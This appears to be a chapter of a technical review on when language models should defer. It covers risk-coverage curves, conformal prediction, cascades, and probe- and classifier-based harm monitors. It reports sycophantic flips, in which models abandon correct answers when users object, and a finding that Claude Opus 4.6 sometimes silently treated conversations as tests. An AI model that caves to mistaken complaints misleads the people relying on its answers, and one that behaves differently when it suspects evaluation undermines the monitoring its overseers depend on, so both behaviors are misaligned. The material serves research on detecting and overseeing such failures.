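AUROC measures how well a signal ranks cases, but a system that defers also needs a cutoff for deciding which cases to hand over. Whether a signal is good enough depends on the cutoff and on what happens to cases after the handover.

### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases the model still answers. *Risk* is the share of those answers that fail, where a failure can be an error or a flip. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty of case $i$ and the system answers whenever $u_i \le \tau$, then

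$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i \le \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i \le \tau \text{ and case } i \text{ fails}\}}{\#\{i : u_i \le \tau\}}$$

Moving the cutoff $\tau$ traces out the *risk-coverage curve*. The five answers in the AUROC example have entropies of 0.69, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09 nats, and the ones at 0.69 and 0.40 flip. Answering all five gives a risk of 40%. Deferring the most uncertain answer lowers the risk to 25%, but deferring the next one raises it to 33%, because that answer does not flip. Deferring a third lowers the risk to zero at 40% coverage.

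A cutoff chosen on one set of cases will partly fit chance features of that set, so its risk has to be measured on held-out cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan set an entropy cutoff on a random half of their Spanish X-ray questions and applied it to the other half, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The model answered 21% of the held-out questions, with errors on 0.6% of them and flips on 1.6%. The cutoff transferred well, but both halves came from the same hospital, and few hospitals would want a system that defers on about four in five questions.

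### What deferring one case in five achieves

At 80% coverage, errors in the same study fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and flips from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The 12.1% leaves out rewordings that change or reverse the question.) For every 1,000 questions, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | All 1,000 | Deferred 200 | Answered 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip | 121 | 75 | 46 |
| Answers that hold | 879 | 125 | 754 |
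| Wrong answers | 86 | 60 | 26 |

Deferring 200 questions by entropy removes 75 flips (62%) and 60 errors (69%). Deferring 200 at random would remove only about 24 flips and 17 errors, so entropy is clearly useful. But 125 of the 200 deferred answers would have held under every rewording. Between 65 and 125 were both stable and correct, depending on how many deferred answers both flip and are wrong. Reviewing the stable, correct answers would provide only reassurance.

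The 46 remaining flips are harder to deal with because they sit among the answers that the system has, in effect, approved.

### Do extra passes help?

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared one pass through the model with two methods that need more computation. In Monte Carlo dropout, the model answers ten times while the software randomly switches off a few of its fine-tuned weights. The second method, an ensemble, averages the probabilities from five copies of the model fine-tuned with different random seeds. The table shows how many Spanish X-ray questions each method could answer while keeping errors at 5%, and how well its uncertainty identified errors.

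| Method | Coverage at 5% errors | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 88.5% | 0.862 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 88.4% | 0.856 |
| Average of five copies | 23.8% | 0.751 |

Dropout matched a single pass because its ten answers were nearly identical. It affected only a small set of added weights, and only 5% of those at a time. A stronger form of dropout might do better.

The ensemble did badly on the Spanish data because its members varied so much. The five copies ranged from 52% to 92% accuracy, and their average was 72.6%. On the Boston X-rays, which came from the hospital that supplied the training data, the ensemble beat the single model. It answered 85.7% of questions correctly, compared with 80.6%, and had half the area under its risk-coverage curve. An engineer who chose a method using the Boston data would therefore have chosen the ensemble, which did worse on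 the Spanish data.

Dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on held-out cases takes little compute, and it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11.1 to 3.6 percentage points. With two options, this can't change how answers rank by uncertainty, but it does make the threshold in a rule such as "defer below 90% confidence" correspond roughly to a 90% chance of being correct.

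### What a conformal guarantee promises

A held-out test only estimates the risk. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out cases to give a guarantee, though a weaker one than it may seem.

For a multiple-choice question, the standard version starts from $n$ questions with known answers. For each one, the system computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. Let $\hat q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new question, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. The guarantee is

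$$P(\text{the list contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 questions and $\alpha = 10\%$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system lists every answer with a probability of at least 30%. An 80–20 split then produces a list with one answer, which the system can give to the user. A 60–40 split produces a list with both, which is a reason to defer. (Researchers also call the guaranteed probability "coverage", although it is a different quantity from the share of cases answered.)

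The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or overconfident, but only as an average over all questions. Suppose half of the lists contain both "yes" and "no". Those lists can't be wrong, so the 10% of lists that the guarantee allows to be wrong could all fall in the other half. One in five of the answers that users see would then be wrong.

The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the old questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when the new cases come from another hospital, with different scanners and patients. For a guarantee about flips, it also fails when the kind of disturbance changes, because cases collected by rewording questions don't represent what happens when a user objects. It fails for jailbreaks too, because the attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the model behave differently than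 it does on ordinary ones.

Sadanandan and Behzadan mention conformal prediction but don't test it. They recommend resetting the entropy cutoff with data from each new hospital. This is sensible, but it requires labeled cases from that hospital before the system can be trusted.

### Asking the model again

Deferring to a person works only if one is available. For flagged X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a second reader or the standard reading without AI. In other settings, the simplest alternative is to challenge the model and take its second answer.

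Whether that helps follows from Lee's break-even rule, by which a challenge raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. As before, $k$ is the share of correct answers that the model gives up and $c$ the share of wrong ones that it corrects. The rule holds because the challenge turns $(1-a)c$ of all answers from wrong to right and $ak$ from right to wrong, so accuracy changes by

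$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

This is positive when $c > a(c+k)$, which is the same condition.

On the school science questions, Qwen3-4B with full replies gained accuracy because it started at 85.9%, below its break-even accuracy of 93.2%. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6%, just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2%, and lost a little accuracy, though the interval for that loss includes zero.

The rule suggests challenging only the answers that a signal flags, because a smaller share of those are correct. In the X-ray example, the 200 answers flagged for deferral were about 70% accurate and the other 800 about 97%. Suppose the X-ray model responded to a challenge as Qwen3-4B did on MMLU, correcting 43.2% of its wrong answers and giving up 13.6% of its right ones. Challenging the flagged answers would then produce a net gain of about 7 correct answers, while challenging the rest would produce a net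 loss of about 94.

This example assumes that $k$ is the same in both groups, which is unlikely, because models usually give up uncertain answers more readily. If $k$ doubled to 27.2% in the flagged group, the group's break-even accuracy would fall to 61%, and challenging its answers would do harm. Flagged answers have a lower $a$ but probably also a higher $k$, so anyone using this approach would first need to measure both rates on them.

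### Why an AUROC of 0.8 can be too low

Lee also tried using a signal to control the model. In the earlier steering tests, adding a vector to the hidden state made the model keep its answer when challenged. This time, Lee added the vector only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. In some versions, Lee added the opposite vector in the remaining cases to encourage the model to change its answer. The classifiers predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81.

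| Model | Best gain with a real gate | Gain with a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

The real gate achieved about 6% of the possible gain for Qwen3-4B and two thirds for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B had little to gain. Here too the models answered without reasoning first, so the gains might differ with full replies.

Signals with an AUROC near 0.8 are better suited to choosing which cases to review than to choosing the answer. Signals of this quality were useful in the X-ray task but almost useless for the steering gate. The tasks differ, and so do the consequences of a mistake. If the X-ray system flags a correct answer, a reviewer loses a little time. If the steering gate mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, the vector keeps the model on the wrong answer. A gate that applies the opposite vector can also push the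 model away from a correct answer.

### Rechecking when confidence is low

A less forceful option is to make the model review its own work when it is unsure. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemini models. The models wrote code over several turns while a simulated user sent valid bug reports and mistaken complaints in equal numbers.

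Before reading each message, the model rated its confidence that its work was complete and correct. If the rating was 0.9 or above, it went straight to the message. Below 0.9, it first listed the main claims its work depended on, with a confidence and supporting evidence for each, then used the list to decide which parts to keep, check or fix. The threshold applies to the model's stated confidence, not to its logits or hidden states.

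| | No list | List every time | List when confidence is below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: valid bug reports fixed | 52.2% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: tasks passed | 57.5% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| Four models: valid bug reports fixed | 55.6% | 39.1% | 46.2% |
| Four models: tasks passed | 43.8% | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Four models: extra tokens per session | 0 | 17,527 | 2,702 |

The gate clearly did better than writing a list every time, and it used 85% fewer extra tokens. Compared with writing no list, it led to more fixed bugs on Gemini 3.8 Flash but not across the four models together, and fewer tasks passed in both comparisons. The gain on 3.8 Flash was a difference of five bug reports out of 23.

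Bui's cost formula shows how unsettled the result is. If a share $q$ of messages are mistaken complaints, the expected cost per message is

$$L = q\,c_{\text{break}}\,p_{\text{break}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1 - p_{\text{fix}})$$

where $p_{\text{break}}$ is the chance of breaking correct work after a mistaken complaint, $p_{\text{fix}}$ is the chance of fixing a real bug, and the two $c$ terms are the costs of each failure. Across the four models, the gate lowered $p_{\text{break}}$ slightly, from 12.8% to 11.1%. With equal shares of both messages, it reduces the total cost only if breaking working code is nearly six times as costly as leaving a bug. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the gate slightly raised $p_{\text{break}}$, it reduces the cost unless breaking code is about 15 times as costly.

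A strict confidence rule did much worse. In a separate test, four models judged whether finished code met each requirement, and Bui made them stand by every claim they had rated at 0.75 confidence or higher, whatever the user said. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct work kept and the share of faulty work fixed, fell to about 0.50 for all four, the same score a model would get by ignoring every objection. The models were evidently confident in many of their mistakes.

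The models did best when they made the record early. In another test, users criticized 75 finished reports and calculations that were in fact correct. The models spoiled 54.7% of them with no record, 45.3% when they made the record after reading the criticism, and 12.0% when they made it before. A reading taken before the criticism can therefore be useful even if nobody uses it as a cutoff, because it preserves an assessment that the criticism hasn't influenced.

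Rechecking can also work without a user. On 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, four models each drafted an answer, rated the claims the answer depended on and rechecked the weakest. Accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points in all of them. But on command-line tasks, the same procedure reduced the strongest model's success rate from 45.3% to 32.8%, a drop that just misses statistical significance.

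### Passing cases to a stronger model

Developers often use a *cascade*, in which a small model handles most cases and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. *ReLope* (2026) decides when to pass on questions about images by using the small model's hidden states from reading the question to predict whether its answer will be correct. *ScoutRoute* (2026) uses a similar estimate, together with confidence from the logits, to choose among several expert models. Combining the two seems reasonable, since adding Lee's probe to confidence also somewhat improved predictions of reversals.

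Some common signals are not good enough to decide when a model should defer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) finds that average token entropy in small models is close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so no cutoff can separate them. Its alternative is to sample five replies, compute their semantic entropy, and send the question to a larger model if the entropy is high. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, which is how much the final answer varies across repeated samples. It worked about as well as semantic entropy on 520 prompt-model combinations, and they used it to decide which answers to withhold or repair.

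All of these systems are designed to detect wrong answers, not answers that will flip. A cascade designed to catch errors will also catch some flips, because errors and flips are both more common when the model's top answers are nearly tied. But it isn't designed to flag a correct answer that the model would abandon at the first objection.

The larger model may also make the same mistakes. In the simulated surveys, Zerhoudi tested what would happen if people checked the 20% of country comparisons on which six models disagreed most. The share of invalid estimates among the rest fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. By rough arithmetic, about nine in ten of the checked comparisons with a clear verdict were invalid, so disagreement was a good guide to which comparisons to check. But there were far more invalid estimates than the 20% limit could cover, including ones where all the models were wrong together.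 About half of the remaining comparisons also had no clear verdict, so an unflagged comparison couldn't be assumed valid.

### Monitors for harmful content

The best-documented cascades in use look for dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a rule with two cutoffs for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If $s$ is the probe's score, the system

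$$\text{decides} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{whatever the larger model says} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Passing about 8% of requests from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade of the two could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Passing too many requests to Flash made the results worse again. The research informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

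McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used probes to find high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe found 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor found 55%. Sending the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model, then averaging the two scores, worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computing. The median worked as a cutoff partly because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. High-stakes conversations are rarer in ordinary traffic, so the median would probably fall among low-stakes ones, and the method would send easy cases to the language model.

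Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead sends every suspicious conversation to a second classifier, even when the first classifier is sure. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms, since a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the system used $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, and replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, removed most of the total. The final system used over 40 times less compute than an earlier single classifier and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

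We can learn little about indecision from these successes. The middle band in the Gemini cascade contains requests that the probe can't classify, but the model itself may be entirely decided on refusing or complying. A model can also be nearly tied between two diagnoses in a conversation that any harm monitor would correctly classify as safe.

The same is true of monitors that look for misaligned behavior. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes methods that inspect a model's internal activity, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The main target is misalignment that the model doesn't put into words. In one such method, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a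 model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found signs that it sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. Such a description could help explain why an answer changed, but it doesn't estimate how likely the answer is to change.

### Setting the cutoff by cost

A simple rule ties the cutoff to costs. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong answer costs $C$, a review costs $r$, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors. Deferring is worthwhile when

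$$p\,d\,C > r, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{r}{dC}$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the system should defer whenever the chance of an error exceeds 6.25%. Applying this threshold requires a well-calibrated estimate of that chance, and fitting a temperature helps with calibration.

Each further step down in coverage buys less. For the X-ray model, the published figures give approximately these returns for every 1,000 questions:

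| Questions deferred | Errors left | Extra reviews per extra error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | – |
| 115 | 44 | 3 |
| 200 | 26 | 5 |
| 790 | 1 | 24 |

A hospital that considers one missed error as bad as ten unnecessary reviews should therefore defer at least 200 questions, but far fewer than 790. The last row comes from the held-out halves, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

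The same signal can also be less worthwhile on a model that flips less often. At 80% coverage, the X-ray cutoff catches 62% of flips and defers 14% of stable answers. If it worked equally well on a model that flipped on only 1% of questions, it would defer about 147 questions per 1,000 to catch 6 flips. That is 24 reviews for each flip caught, compared with fewer than three on the X-rays.

The failures that harm monitors look for are usually rare, which is one reason their designers penalize false alarms so heavily. When the Gemini cascade's designers chose their cutoffs, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as heavily as a missed attack, because they considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

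Reviewers also have limited time. At five minutes each, 200 X-ray referrals take nearly 17 hours. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which studies the screening of web traffic for attacks, handles this with a fixed "benign budget", the share of harmless requests that can be sent to the slower second stage. A budget keeps the workload stable but lets the risk vary. If a new scanner makes the model less certain about every image, a fixed entropy cutoff will send reviewers too many cases, while a fixed budget will let through answers that the old cutoff would have stopped. Overloaded reviewers may also start approving referrals without much thought, which lowers $d$ and therefore the value of every deferral.

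No cutoff handles confident flips well, because catching them means deferring many sound answers too. These flips also go unnoticed unless someone checks the answers the system didn't flag. In the X-ray example, rewording the questions behind 50 randomly chosen unflagged answers would reveal about three flips on average. The other 43 would remain undetected, but the hospital could roughly estimate how many flips its deferral rule misses.
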